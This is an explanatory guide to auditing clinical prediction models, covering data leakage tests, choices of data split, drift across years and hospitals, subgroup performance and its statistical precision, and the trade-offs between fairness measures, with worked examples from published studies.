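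Auditors can measure how recognisable patients are before anyone trains a prediction model. Hendel (2026), in *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs*, proposes two tests for data with repeated rows per patient, such as hourly rows from intensive care. The identity test pairs a row with either a later row from the same patient or another patient's row from that same later hour, and a classifier predicts whether both rows come from the same patient. In the timing test, a classifier predicts which of two rows from one patient came first. If the rows carry no information about identity or order, the expected AUROC is 0.5 in both tests.

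On a public dataset of 40,336 intensive-care stays, the identity test gave an AUROC of 0.916. It reached 0.879 using only the number of times staff had measured each item in the previous six hours, without the results. The AUROC rose to 0.993 when Hendel filled each gap with the patient's last measurement, a very common step called carrying forward. A sodium of 131, for example, is then repeated in every row until the next blood test, so neighbouring rows share exact values.

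Hendel then trained models to predict sepsis within 12 hours, first with each test patient's hours split between the training and test data, and later with all of a patient's hours in one or the other.

| | Patients' hours divided at random | Patients kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, raw values | 0.724 | 0.694 |
| AUROC, values carried forward | 0.887 | 0.740 |
| Apparent benefit of carrying forward | 0.163 | 0.046 |

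Carrying forward helped, but the random split made the benefit look more than three times as large as it was. A high identity score is only a warning. When Hendel let the models train on only the earlier hours of test patients, once the outcomes of those hours were known, the overlap no longer raised the score.

The timing test gave an AUROC of 0.718, which led Hendel to check how well time alone predicts sepsis. Among patients with complete follow-up, the hour of the stay had an AUROC of 0.728. Adding the measurement counts raised it to 0.761, and adding the clinical values raised it only to 0.779. When a model makes repeated predictions during a stay, an auditor should ask for the AUROC of the hour alone and of the hour with measurement counts. Neither test can detect oversampling before the split or tuning on the test set.

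### What bioLeak can detect

*bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026) presents an R package that builds safer splits and then runs four diagnostics on the fitted model. The first compares the model's AUROC with the average AUROC after shuffling the labels. The second checks whether the folds are associated with hospitals or laboratory batches. The third, the target scan, checks predictors one at a time and then jointly to find any too closely related to the outcome. The fourth searches for near-duplicate rows.

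Korkmaz tested the shuffling diagnostic on 9,000 simulated datasets. The most informative datasets contained no real signal, so only a leak could raise the AUROC above 0.5.

| Leaking predictor | AUROC | Share flagged, 250 rows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 9% |
| Average outcome of the patient's rows | about 0.72 | 100% |
| Average outcome of the laboratory batch | about 0.73 | 100% |
| The outcome with some noise added | 0.99 | 100% |
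| A later value of a blood marker | about 0.50 | 9% |

The last leak is undetectable here by design, because the marker carries no information when there is no real signal. Among datasets with a real signal, the diagnostic also flagged 84% of those without a leak, because it responds to any predictive skill. It will therefore flag almost any useful hospital model. Korkmaz calls the second row "subject overlap", but these simulations always kept each patient's records on the same side of the split, so they do not show whether bioLeak detects a patient who appears in both the training and test data.

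In one example, the target scan did better at separating leaks from real signal. Korkmaz added three leaking predictors to data on ovarian cancer survival, which raised the AUROC from 0.717 to 0.810. The one-at-a-time scan missed the strongest of them because its AUROC alone was 0.77, well below the scan's limit of 0.95, but the joint scan detected the leakage.

The same data came from 14 studies, and when each study in turn served as the test set, the duplicate search still found 21,435 nearly identical pairs. The search counts only pairs split between training and test data, so in this design both members of each pair must come from different studies. Korkmaz argues that these pairs could not have inflated the result because copies within a study stay together, but that reasoning does not cover pairs from different studies. Some pairs may simply be similar tumours, and the count depends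 heavily on the similarity limit. A duplicate search is still needed when a whole study or hospital is held out.

### Random, by-date and by-hospital splits

The right split also depends on where and when the hospital will use the model.

| Split | Question it answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random, by patient | How well does the model work on other patients from the same hospitals and years? | Little, since developers can choose any share |
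| By date | How well will it work on next year's patients? | The newest data are missing from training |
| By hospital | How well will it work at a hospital that supplied no training data? | The test set is only as large as that hospital, and one hospital may not be typical |

Different ways of splitting the data can produce test sets of very different sizes. *Heterogeneous readmission prediction with hierarchical effect decomposition and regularization* (2026) used 66,885 observations from a Wisconsin health system. Holding out one hospital left 1,378 for testing, and holding out the year 2020 left 13,016. If 10% of patients were readmitted, the hospital test set would contain about 138 readmissions and the 2020 test set about 1,300. A measured sensitivity of 60% would then have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points in the hospital test set and 3 in the 2020 test set. However, the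 2020 test set represents an ordinary year poorly because 2020 was the first year of the pandemic.

A split by date leaves some patients in both the training and test data, because many return. For the 24-hour mortality model, whose protocol allows no training patients in the test year, the auditor should remove the returning patients' earlier admissions from the training data. Removing these patients from the test year instead would leave out many of the chronically ill people the model will score. The auditor can then repeat the test with the earlier admissions restored, since a live model would legitimately have been trained on them. Outcomes in the training data must also have been known by the cut-off date, so a 30-day readmission model needs a 30-day gap before the test period.

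Splitting by date requires true dates, which MIMIC does not provide. *Identifying and evaluating barriers for the implementation of machine learning* instead split the data at the hospital's change of record software around 2008, and excluded the 11.4% of patients who appeared in both systems. A drop in performance from the earlier data to the later data could come from the new software as easily as from the passage of time.

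### How performance changes between years and hospitals

Where at least the year is known, an auditor can follow the four-stage framework from Schuessler, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic framework to validate clinical machine learning models locally*. The auditor trains and tests on different combinations of years, tracks how the patients and their outcomes change, compares training on more data with training on recent data, and finally checks which predictors and which patients' data help the model, in order to drop the rest. Schuessler and colleagues applied the framework to over 24,000 cancer patients who started treatment between 2010 and 2022, predicting emergency visits and hospital stays within 180 days, and found moderate drift.

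Models trained on older data sometimes perform nearly as well as those trained on recent data. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* trained a model on Hong Kong data from each year between 2008 and 2017 and tested every version on data from 2018. The AUROC was 0.852 for the model trained on 2008 data, 0.881 for 2013 and 0.878 for 2017.

Small changes can still matter on the ward. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* applied a sepsis model trained on data from 2008–2010 to patients from 2017–2019, with an alert threshold of 10%. Per 100 intensive-care patients, the model missed one more of the 11 with sepsis than it had in 2008–2010, and raised 7 more false alarms among the other 89.

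A model can also rank patients well while its predicted risks are inaccurate. The model in *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* kept an AUROC of 0.88 in 152 later patients. But its calibration slope was 0.58 instead of the ideal 1, meaning that its high predicted risks were too high and its low ones too low. It also overestimated risk on average.

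A very large drop in AUROC on later data is a reason to recheck the original score. *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections (2020–2024)* reports an AUROC of 0.924 in cross-validation on 2020–2023 data and 0.586 on 60 patients from 2024. The outcome was half as common in 2024, but a change in frequency alone does not lower an AUROC. An auditor would check the cross-validation for the contamination routes described above before attributing the drop to drift.

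A model's performance often drops more when it is tested on data from another hospital than on data from another year. In Hendel's intensive-care data from two hospital systems, models trained on other patients from the test hospital had AUROCs about 0.05 to 0.10 higher than models trained only on the other hospital. The second Epic sepsis model's performance also varied across four health systems, even after local retraining.

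Lasko and colleagues note that adding a new hospital's data to the training set can restore performance at that hospital but leave it close to chance at a third. They also point out that a model can score higher at a new hospital simply because more of its patients are easy to classify. Developers with data from several hospitals should therefore hold out each one in turn and report every result, since an average would hide a hospital where the model fails.

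Marconi and Cabitza (2025) surveyed 13 years of leading medical informatics journals and found that fewer than 4% of studies had tested a system on data from a different setting. A hospital that buys a model trained elsewhere can run this test itself on all its own records, provided the vendor did not train or tune the model on any of them.

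## Measuring performance in each patient subgroup

A model's average performance can hide its failure in one group of patients, just as it can hide its failure at one hospital. To find such groups, the auditor repeats the main measurements in each subgroup, a set of patients who share a characteristic such as age, sex, race, insurance or ward. The calculations are easy, but hospitals often record these characteristics badly, and many subgroups have too few outcomes to measure performance precisely.

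### Choosing groups and checking how staff recorded them

Auditors can choose some subgroups based on the model's intended use. A mortality model that relies on creatinine may predict poorly for patients on dialysis, whose creatinine is always high, and a model trained mainly on medical wards may predict poorly for surgical patients. They can choose others based on known inequities in care. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested an audit procedure on synthetic patients with 15 social and demographic characteristics. They argue that an audit limited to race and sex misses gaps linked to insurance, income, education and housing. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* tested an organ-failure score on 64,015 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-IV and found that it ranked patients less well if their primary language was not English.

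For each characteristic, the auditor finds out who recorded it, when, and whether anyone asked the patient. Lu and colleagues took patients' sex from a field called "gender_source_value" and needed the database's documentation to learn that it meant biological sex. They thought their race and ethnicity data were likely inaccurate because the entries at one Stanford clinic often differed from what patients said about themselves.

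Recording patients under the wrong group tends to make the difference in sensitivity between groups look smaller. Suppose a model flags 40% of the patients who die in one group and 60% in another. If one in five of the deaths recorded under each group belongs to the other, the measured sensitivities are 44% and 56%, so a 20-point gap is measured as 12 points.

Patients with missing subgroup data need their own row in the results table. In the SOFA-2 study, these patients had higher mortality, and the model's calibration was particularly poor for them. One possible reason is that people who arrive unconscious cannot answer questions. Excluding patients with missing data may therefore remove the group for whom the model works worst. Some datasets lack a subgroup field entirely. Moshawih, Gharaibeh and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Pharmacotherapy-Driven Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Using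 Interpretable Machine Learning*, could compare only men and women, because Jordan's national health record does not include ethnicity or socioeconomic status.

### What to report for each group

*Fairness Gaps Persist in Clinical AI Metrics* describes a review that found 63 different fairness metrics in 42 publications. An auditor needs only a few, calculated at the threshold the ward will use. In an invented example, the auditor of the 24-hour mortality model splits the 20,000 test patients by whether they need an interpreter.

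| | No interpreter | Interpreter needed | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Deaths | 450 (2.5%) | 50 (2.5%) | 500 (2.5%) |
| Deaths flagged (sensitivity) | 260 (58%) | 20 (40%) | 280 (56%) |
| Survivors flagged (false-positive rate) | 1,440 (8.2%) | 100 (5.1%) | 1,540 (7.9%) |
| Positive predictive value | 15% | 17% | 15% |
| Deaths predicted (sum of risks) | 465 | 35 | 500 |
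| Observed deaths ÷ predicted deaths | 0.97 | 1.43 | 1.00 |
| Net benefit at a 5% threshold | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.010 |

The model misses 60% of the deaths among patients who need an interpreter, compared with 42% among other patients, even though its positive predictive value is slightly higher for patients who need an interpreter. This may be because the model predicts only 35 deaths in this group when 50 occur, as the calibration row shows, so fewer patients cross the threshold. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* recommends reporting net benefit by group as well.

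The most important row depends on what the alert does. For readmission and sepsis models, Roy and colleagues prioritise missed cases, because a missed patient doesn't get extra help or urgent treatment. For mortality models, they point out that a false alarm can also do harm, such as by prompting a premature conversation about the end of life. The 24-hour model's alert only brings a senior doctor to the bedside, which carries less of that risk, so a gap in sensitivity is more worrying than a gap in false alarms.

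### Why AUROC alone can hide a gap

The protocol also requires the AUROC in each group, but AUROC does not detect miscalibration. If the model halved every predicted risk among patients who need an interpreter, the AUROC for that group would stay the same, but patients whose predicted risk had been between 5% and 10% would no longer trigger the alert.

A subgroup can have a lower AUROC but a higher sensitivity than another. Moshawih and colleagues' model for predicting cardiovascular disease had an AUROC of 0.854 in women and 0.757 in men. At the chosen threshold, it identified 90% of the men who developed the disease and 76% of the women who did. It also flagged 51% of the men who stayed healthy, compared with 20% of the women. A reader who saw only the AUROCs would conclude that the model performs worse in men, and would not learn that it misses a larger share of the women who develop the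 disease.

Many studies still publish little besides summary measures such as AUROC for each subgroup. *Responsible AI for Sepsis Prediction* reports that the AUROC of its intensive-care mortality model was 0.935 for patients aged 18 to 40 and 0.826 for those over 80. Its subgroup table gives only AUROC and AUPRC, so a hospital cannot use it to work out how many deaths an alert would miss in any age group.

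### Intersecting groups

A model can perform equally well for men and women, and across insurance types, yet perform poorly for one combination of sex and insurance type. In this invented example, each cell shows how many of 100 deaths the model flagged.

| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicaid | 40 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 110 of 200 |
| Private insurance | 70 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 110 of 200 |
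| Both types | 110 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 220 of 400 |

Sensitivity is 55% in every total but ranges from 40% to 70% across the cells, each of which represents a combination of patient characteristics. Most existing tools compare one characteristic at a time, so Souligne (2026) presents Fairlogue, a Python toolkit that extends the usual fairness measures to combinations.

The number of combinations of patient characteristics grows fast. Five age bands, two sexes, five racial groups and three types of insurance make 150 cells, so 500 deaths would leave an average of about three per cell. Naming a few combinations in advance is better, and Roy and colleagues named three.

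### How precise the figures are

For sensitivity, the relevant sample size is the number of patients who had the outcome. A group of 2,000 patients with 50 deaths supplies only 50 observations. The Wilson interval shows how much uncertainty this leaves. If the model catches a share p of n events, the 95% interval is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

If a model catches 30 of 40 events, its sensitivity is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 86%. If it catches 300 of 400, the interval is about 71% to 79%.

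Before the test, the auditor can calculate how many events each group needs. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference between sensitivities p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level requires about 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² events per group.

| True sensitivities | Events needed in each group | Patients in each group if 2.5% die |
|---|---|---|
| 75% and 70% | 1,250 | 50,000 |
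| 75% and 65% | 330 | 13,000 |
| 75% and 55% | 85 | 3,400 |

If one group is much larger than the other, the smaller one needs fewer events, about 180 instead of 330 in the middle row. With 50 deaths among patients who need an interpreter and 450 among the rest, the hospital can reliably detect only gaps of about 20 points or more.

Whether a performance gap is statistically significant depends on the size of the group as well as the size of the gap. In Roy and colleagues' simulations, the number of diseases for which a characteristic showed a significant gap had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the size of the gap. The correlation rose to 0.78 when they divided each gap by the smallest gap detectable with the data. They warn that an audit may find no significant gap because none exists, because it covered the wrong features, or because the group was too small.

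Checking whether two groups' intervals overlap, as auditors often do, can miss a real difference. In the interpreter example, the intervals for sensitivity just overlap, at 28% to 54% and 53% to 62%. But the interval for the difference, calculated by combining the two Wilson intervals, runs from 3 to 31 points and excludes zero.

### Many comparisons and false alarms

If a model works equally well for everyone and the auditor makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Roy and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps an audit reports. It ranks the p-values from lowest to highest and compares the lowest of 20 with 0.05/20 (0.0025), the second lowest with 2 × 0.05/20, and so on. The gap for patients who need an interpreter has a p-value of about 0.016,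 which would be above the 0.0025 threshold if it were the lowest of 20.

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real gaps in small groups even harder to find. A reasonable compromise is to name a handful of main comparisons in the protocol and correct only for those. The auditor then treats any other large gap as a reason to collect more data.

### "No significant difference" is not equality

*P-WIN deployment*, a study of a model that predicts deterioration in children's intensive care, states that the model "exhibited fairness" because no difference in sensitivity was statistically significant. Sensitivity was 83% in white patients and 57% in Black patients (p = 0.07). The published intervals imply that the true gap could be anything from zero to about 52 points, so the model could be fair or could miss deterioration far more often in Black children than in white children.

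With large samples, the reverse mistake is to treat a statistically significant difference as clinically important. *Machine learning-based early warning system for hemodynamic deterioration in cardiovascular ICU patients* tested a model on 50,949 patients and reported an AUROC of 0.841 in women and 0.848 in men. The difference was significant (p = 0.045), but few clinicians would notice it.

To show that a model works about equally well for two groups, the hospital must decide in advance the largest gap it would tolerate, for example 10 points of sensitivity. The whole interval for the difference must lie within 10 points of zero. By this rule, the results for both the children's model and the interpreter example are inconclusive. If the true sensitivity is 75% in both groups, the hospital needs about 390 events in each group for an 80% chance of meeting the 10-point limit.

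Few hospitals have that many events in their smaller groups, and some studies leave such groups out. *P-WIN deployment* omitted groups with fewer than 10 events. *Development and evaluation of cardiovascular disease risk prediction models* excluded Asian patients and other smaller ethnic groups from its fairness check because together they made up 6% of the cohort. An auditor can instead report the counts and the interval, and mark the group "too few events to assess". Adding patients from earlier years or another hospital may later provide enough events.

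### Two models at Stanford

Lu and colleagues' 2022 audit illustrates these problems. Stanford was considering two models for choosing patients for advance care planning, in which clinicians ask seriously ill people what care they would want. Epic's model is a regression that uses 46 inputs to predict death within a year. Stanford's own model uses 13,189 inputs to predict death in 3 to 12 months.

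The team based its labels on clinicians' predictions instead of waiting to see who died. It asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if a patient died within a year, or within two years in primary care, and counted "no" as a positive label. In primary care, 70 clinicians labelled 344 patients. On the general wards, 18 doctors supplied 413 labels, and two oncologists on the research team supplied 225. Many labels had no matching score or demographic data. On the wards and in oncology, this excluded 25% to 27% of the labels for Epic's model and 44% to 45% for Stanford's.

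| Setting and model | Labelled cases | Positive | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Positive labels ÷ predicted deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care, Epic | 338 | 68 | 37% | 83% | 4.1 |
| Oncology, Epic | 150 | 105 | 27% | 88% | 3.0 |
| Oncology, Stanford | 114 | 79 | 89% | 82% | 1.7 |
| General wards, Epic | 305 | 133 | 20% | 76% | 2.5 |
| General wards, Stanford | 225 | 99 | 69% | 80% | 1.5 |

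The comparison favours Stanford's model somewhat, because clinicians could see its flag when they answered, and one oncologist occasionally looked at it. The last column doesn't measure calibration against actual deaths. In primary care, it also compares answers to a two-year question with a one-year prediction.

The audit found no differences by sex. The clearest gap was by age. In primary care, Epic's model flagged 2 of the 25 positive patients in their sixties and seventies but 13 of the 16 in their nineties.

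Lu and colleagues emphasise their finding on Hispanic patients in oncology whose race was recorded as "Other". Epic's model flagged 2 of 22 positive cases in this group (9%), compared with 26 of the other 83 (31%). The gap is 22 percentage points, with an interval of about 1 to 35. Some patients appear more than once because they returned to hospital, so the interval understates the uncertainty. Calibration was also worse in this group, with 6.9 positive labels for every predicted death, compared with 3.0 overall. Either the model underestimated these patients' risk or the oncologists overestimated it. Lu and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, because the oncologists gave positive labels to similar shares of Hispanic patients (73%) and all patients (70%).

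When the team split the group by sex, Epic's model had flagged 0 of 13 men and 2 of 9 women. Lu and colleagues present this as a benefit of looking at intersecting groups, but the difference is weak evidence because two flags placed at random among the 22 cases would both go to women 16% of the time. The paper concludes that Epic's model tended to miss Hispanic men in all three settings, but there were only one positive case among Hispanic men in primary care and three on the general wards.

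The team estimated its confidence intervals by resampling the data, which gives a result of 0 of 13 an interval from 0% to 0%, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 23%. Resampling also made several groups with only one positive patient look significantly worse than average. Lu and colleagues recognise the problem, treat results based on fewer than ten patients as inconclusive, and recommend using exact intervals and printing the fractions. The groups were small partly because the team had calculated its sample sizes for overall calibration, which required only 19 cases in oncology.

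The quality of the race data limited the audit as well, and the main tables don't show how many patients had no recorded race.

The work took an average of 115 person-hours per setting, including 48 on processing and analysing data, 24 on requesting labels, 24 on organising gifts of chocolate for the clinicians who supplied the labels, and 15 on calculating sample sizes. The team estimates that a repeat would take 75 hours because much of the code and the slides already exist.

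### An intensive-care model with five flagged groups

A more recent audit included far more patients but measured less. In *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues (2026) used data from the first six hours in intensive care to predict death in hospital within 30 days, and tested the model on 9,806 MIMIC-IV patients. They flagged a group if its AUROC was more than 0.03 below the overall 0.897, or if its average predicted risk differed from its observed death rate by more than 2 percentage points.

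| Flagged group | Patients | Death rate | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 80 or over | 1,840 | 17.1% | AUROC 0.853 |
| Mixed medical and surgical unit | 1,559 | 12.4% | AUROC 0.857 |
| Black patients | 895 | 7.7% | Predicted risk 2.4 points too high |
| Other or unknown race | 1,826 | 16.7% | Predicted risk 3.0 points too low |
| Other types of unit | 819 | 2.4% | Predicted risk 2.2 points too high |

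These fixed cut-offs don't account for uncertainty. The medical intensive-care unit was not flagged because its AUROC was 0.8673, just above the limit of 0.8669. For the 272 Asian patients, predicted risk was 1.8 points too low, just inside the limit. But that group had only about 33 deaths, so chance could move the observed rate by about 4 points in either direction. The lack of a flag is therefore weak evidence that the model is well calibrated for these patients.

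A limit of 2 points also allows a larger relative error in some groups than in others. In the other types of unit, the model predicted nearly twice as many deaths as occurred. Among patients of other or unknown race, the gap in points was larger, but the model predicted about 18% too few deaths. Dividing observed by predicted deaths shows the relative error in each group.

Ismukhamedova and colleagues checked 18 groups on two measures without correcting for multiple comparisons, and they call the results exploratory. They do not report sensitivity by group at any threshold, so the audit cannot show what share of deaths in each group an alert would miss.

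### Comparing similar patients across groups

Group averages cannot show whether two patients with the same illness get the same prediction. *Integrating Group and Individual Fairness Auditing in Clinical AI* (Xu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) presents EquiLense, a tool that tests this. The tool needs the model's predictions and the patients' data but does not retrain the model.

EquiLense takes each patient in the largest group, such as white patients, and finds all other patients with nearly the same clinical features. It calculates the absolute difference between each pair's predicted risks, then averages these differences by the matched patient's group. Pairs within the largest group provide the baseline, because their predictions also differ. A second version compares every group with every other.

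Xu and colleagues applied the tool to a model of delirium after surgery, using records of 59,047 patients. The model had an AUROC of 0.78. On average, predictions differed by 0.074 between similar white patients and by 0.119 between similar white and Asian patients, an excess of 0.045. Removing race and ethnicity from the model's inputs reduced the differences between most groups and lowered the AUROC only slightly, to 0.77.

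The tool averages absolute differences, so the excess does not show whether Asian patients received higher or lower predictions. The tool also does not use outcomes. If Asian patients develop delirium less often than other patients with the same recorded features, different predictions may be correct. Xu and colleagues accept that a high value may reflect bias, a poor definition of similarity or a real clinical difference, and describe the tool as a way to screen for problems.

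The definition of similarity strongly affects the result. When Xu and colleagues measured the consistency of predictions between similar patients, the gaps were smaller with the full set of clinical features than with only age, body mass index and a score for other illnesses. The shorter list may have paired patients who differed in important ways. The features can also carry inequities, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor has fewer recorded illnesses and may be paired with someone healthier.

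The default distance is also a problem because it uses cosine similarity, which compares the pattern of a patient's values and ignores their overall size. On standardised data, someone slightly above average in both age and number of illnesses can count as identical to someone far above average in both. An auditor who uses EquiLense should ask clinicians to read a sample of the pairs and should repeat the analysis with other features and distances. The auditor should also report which group received the higher predictions and how often each group had the outcome.

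## Deciding what a difference between subgroups means

An auditor who finds that a model misses more deaths in one group than in another has to work out why before calling the model unfair, because large gaps between groups can occur even when every predicted risk is correct. Suppose a model gives every patient a predicted risk of death of either 5% or 30%, and both figures are correct in both groups. The alert threshold is 20%, so the model flags only the patients at 30%.

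| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 5% risk | 800 | 500 |
| Patients at 30% risk | 200 | 500 |
| Deaths | 100 | 175 |
| Deaths flagged (sensitivity) | 60 (60%) | 150 (86%) |
| Survivors flagged (false-positive rate) | 140 (16%) | 350 (42%) |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 30% |
| AUROC | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Net benefit at a 20% threshold | 0.025 | 0.0625 |
| Net benefit of flagging everyone | −0.125 | −0.031 |

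The model misses 40% of the deaths in group A and 14% in group B, while survivors in group B are nearly three times as likely as those in group A to get a false alarm. Yet patients with the same risk get the same treatment, whichever group they belong to.

Net benefit shows whether the alert is worth having in each group. It is the share of patients who are true positives, minus the share who are false positives multiplied by the odds of the threshold. At a 20% threshold the odds are 0.25, so net benefit is 0.025 in group A and 0.150 − 0.350 × 0.25 = 0.0625 in group B. In both groups the alert does better than flagging nobody, which scores 0, or flagging everybody.

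### Why equal error rates and equal calibration conflict

A hospital could try to make the sensitivities equal. Raising group A's to 86% would mean flagging 514 of its 800 low-risk patients, which would catch 26 more deaths and add 489 false alarms. Group A's net benefit would fall to −0.071, worse than having no model. Lowering group B's to 60% would mean not flagging 150 patients with a 30% risk, of whom 45 would die, and the false-positive rates would still differ, at 16% in group A and 30% in group B.

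The conflict follows from how the measures relate to each other. In a group where a share π of patients have the outcome,

positive predictive value = sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + false-positive rate × (1 − π)]

In group A, 10% of patients die, and in group B, 17.5% die. If the model had group A's sensitivity and false-positive rate in both groups, its positive predictive value would be 30% in group A and 45% in group B, so patients with the same alert would have different risks of death.

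Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a general version for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups among people who have the outcome, and the same among people who don't. A score can meet all three only if prediction is perfect or the outcome is equally common in both groups, and it can come close only if the data are close to one of those cases. In the example, the average predicted risk among patients who die is 20% in group A and 26% in group B. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) describes the same conflict between predictive values and error rates.

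The positive predictive values in the table are equal because the model has only one risk level above the threshold. If group B's flagged patients had risks between 25% and 80%, its positive predictive value could be higher than group A's even with perfect calibration.

### Comparing net benefit between groups

Group B's higher net benefit doesn't mean that its patients are better off. More of them die, so an alert has more deaths to find. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, point out that a policy of treating nobody has a net benefit of 0 in every group, although it does more harm where the disease is common. They propose a measure that includes the outcome rate:

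subgroup net benefit = 1 − π + λ × net benefit

Here λ is the share of bad outcomes that treatment prevents. If treatment prevents half the deaths in the example, the alert raises group A from 0.900 to 0.913 and group B from 0.825 to 0.856. Group B is still worse off, but the gap narrows from 0.075 to 0.056.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues applied the measure to a model that predicts diabetes within five years, using 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a research database. With nobody treated, the value per 10,000 people was 9,801 for white people and 9,380 for Asian people. Using the model to choose people for a lifestyle programme raised these to 9,808 and 9,435. Enrolling a random 5% of people also narrowed the gap, but by making both groups worse off, so a narrower gap alone does not show that a change is an improvement.

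### Four ways that groups can differ

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, work out which gaps to expect given how the groups differ. They consider the best possible model, which gives each patient the true average risk of people with the same predictors. The table shows what is guaranteed to hold for that model under four patterns of difference between groups. Equal calibration means that a given predicted risk corresponds to the same observed frequency in every group.

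| Pattern | How the groups differ | Equal calibration? | Equal sensitivity and false-positive rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | One group has more high-risk features, but the same features carry the same risk | Yes | No |
| Outcome shift | The same features carry different risks, because of something the record omits | Only if group is a predictor | No |
| Label shift | The disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both | Only if group is a predictor | Only if group is not a predictor |
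| Presentation shift | The disease is equally common but looks different | Only if group is a predictor | No |

Covariate and outcome shift apply when the features help cause the outcome, as when old age and kidney disease raise the risk of death. Label and presentation shift apply when the outcome causes the features, as when pneumonia causes a fever. Real groups often differ in several of these ways at once. Under any of these shifts, some performance measures may differ between groups, even with unlimited data and a perfect fit.

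### Reweighting to control for case mix

Pfohl and colleagues test whether a difference in case mix (the mix of features or risks in each group) explains a performance gap by reweighting the whole test population to resemble the group. The auditor chooses what to control for, such as the predictors or the predicted risk, and weights each patient by the estimated probability that someone with those values belongs to the group. If the group's own performance is close to the weighted performance of the whole population, the chosen factor explains the gap.

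In the example, sensitivity is 76% in the whole population of 2,000 and 86% in group B. Group B contains 500 of the 1,300 patients at 5% risk and 500 of the 700 at 30%, so the weights are 0.38 and 0.71. The weighted population, like group B, has equal numbers at each risk. Its sensitivity is also 86%, so the difference in predicted risks accounts for the whole gap.

Controlling for the predictors tests whether patients with the same recorded features have the same outcomes in every group. Controlling for the predicted risk tests for equal calibration. Passing either test does not show that the model is good. If covariate shift holds, even a very poor model passes the first test if it ignores group membership. The first test is also uninformative when the groups' features hardly overlap, because there are few similar patients to compare across groups.

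Pfohl and colleagues simulated each pattern, training on 50,000 cases and testing on 20,000, and the results generally matched the theory. Adding group membership as a predictor made the predicted risks more accurate, except under covariate shift or when the features already revealed the group. It often raised sensitivity while lowering specificity, or the reverse, but net benefit improved along with accuracy.

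They also used California census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 and whether they were enrolled in public health insurance. People's features explained more of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups for income than for insurance. For insurance, adding race and ethnicity improved predictions in nearly every group. None of the experiments used hospital records, which have far more predictors and make the weights harder to estimate.

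### When selection bias invalidates the tests

All these tests assume that the data represent the patients the model will score. If a patient's chance of being in the data depends only on group or on features that the model uses, the best model that includes group as a predictor is still calibrated for everyone. If that chance depends on both the outcome and the group, calibration is no longer guaranteed, and an auditor cannot detect the problem from the data alone.

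In one of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, the dataset kept 80% of the people without the outcome from each group, but 50% of those with the outcome from one group and only 25% from the other. Among people whose true risk is 20%, the outcome therefore appears in 14% of those selected from the first group and 7% of those selected from the second. A model trained on these data with group as a predictor would predict those figures and look perfectly calibrated in both groups, while underestimating everyone's risk and the second group's most.

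A hospital could have this problem if patients from one group more often die somewhere its records do not cover. To find out, the auditor needs outside information, such as a death registry or the charts of excluded patients.

### The case for treating unequal error rates as a harm

Some scholars object to using calibration as the measure of fairness. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) argues that calibration concerns what to believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns how to treat them, and proposes comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives. In the example, group A has 3.5 false alarms for each missed death and group B has 14. If an alert leads to an unpleasant test, group B's survivors bear more of that burden, even though the 30% estimate was accurate.

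A bad model can also be well calibrated. Suppose the model predicted a 10% risk for everyone in group A. It would be perfectly calibrated, since 10% of the group die, but it would flag nobody and miss all 100 deaths. Group A's net benefit would drop from 0.025 to 0. The unequal error rates would indicate a real fault, which better predictors could correct. Hellman likewise notes that more accurate algorithms reduce the unfairness.

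The strongest reply is that forcing error rates to be equal can hurt both groups, as it would in the example. This is compatible with Hellman's claim that unequal ratios are a reason to suspect unfairness but do not themselves constitute it. The sensible course for an auditor is to investigate every large gap in error rates but not to fail a model on the gap alone.

### Finding the cause and choosing a remedy

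The auditor can check the possible causes in this order.

| Possible cause | Check | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Calculate the interval for the gap | Collect more data | Delay, while a real fault may continue |
| Case mix | Reweight by predictors or predicted risk | Often none; sometimes better predictors | New measurements and retraining |
| Label error | Compare with a measure from another source | Relabel and retrain | Chart review and the developer's help |
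| Missing data | Compare how often staff record each predictor | Record more, or restrict use to patients with enough data | Staff time, or patients without alerts |
| Model misfit | Compare predicted and observed risks in each group | Recalibrate, set a group threshold or retrain | Enough outcomes are needed in every group |

Chance should be checked first because it is the easiest explanation to test, although small groups often have too few patients to give a clear answer. Label error has to be checked before misfit because recalibration makes a model agree with its label, even if the label is wrong. The algorithm that used cost as a stand-in for health needs already predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients, so recalibrating it against cost would not have helped.

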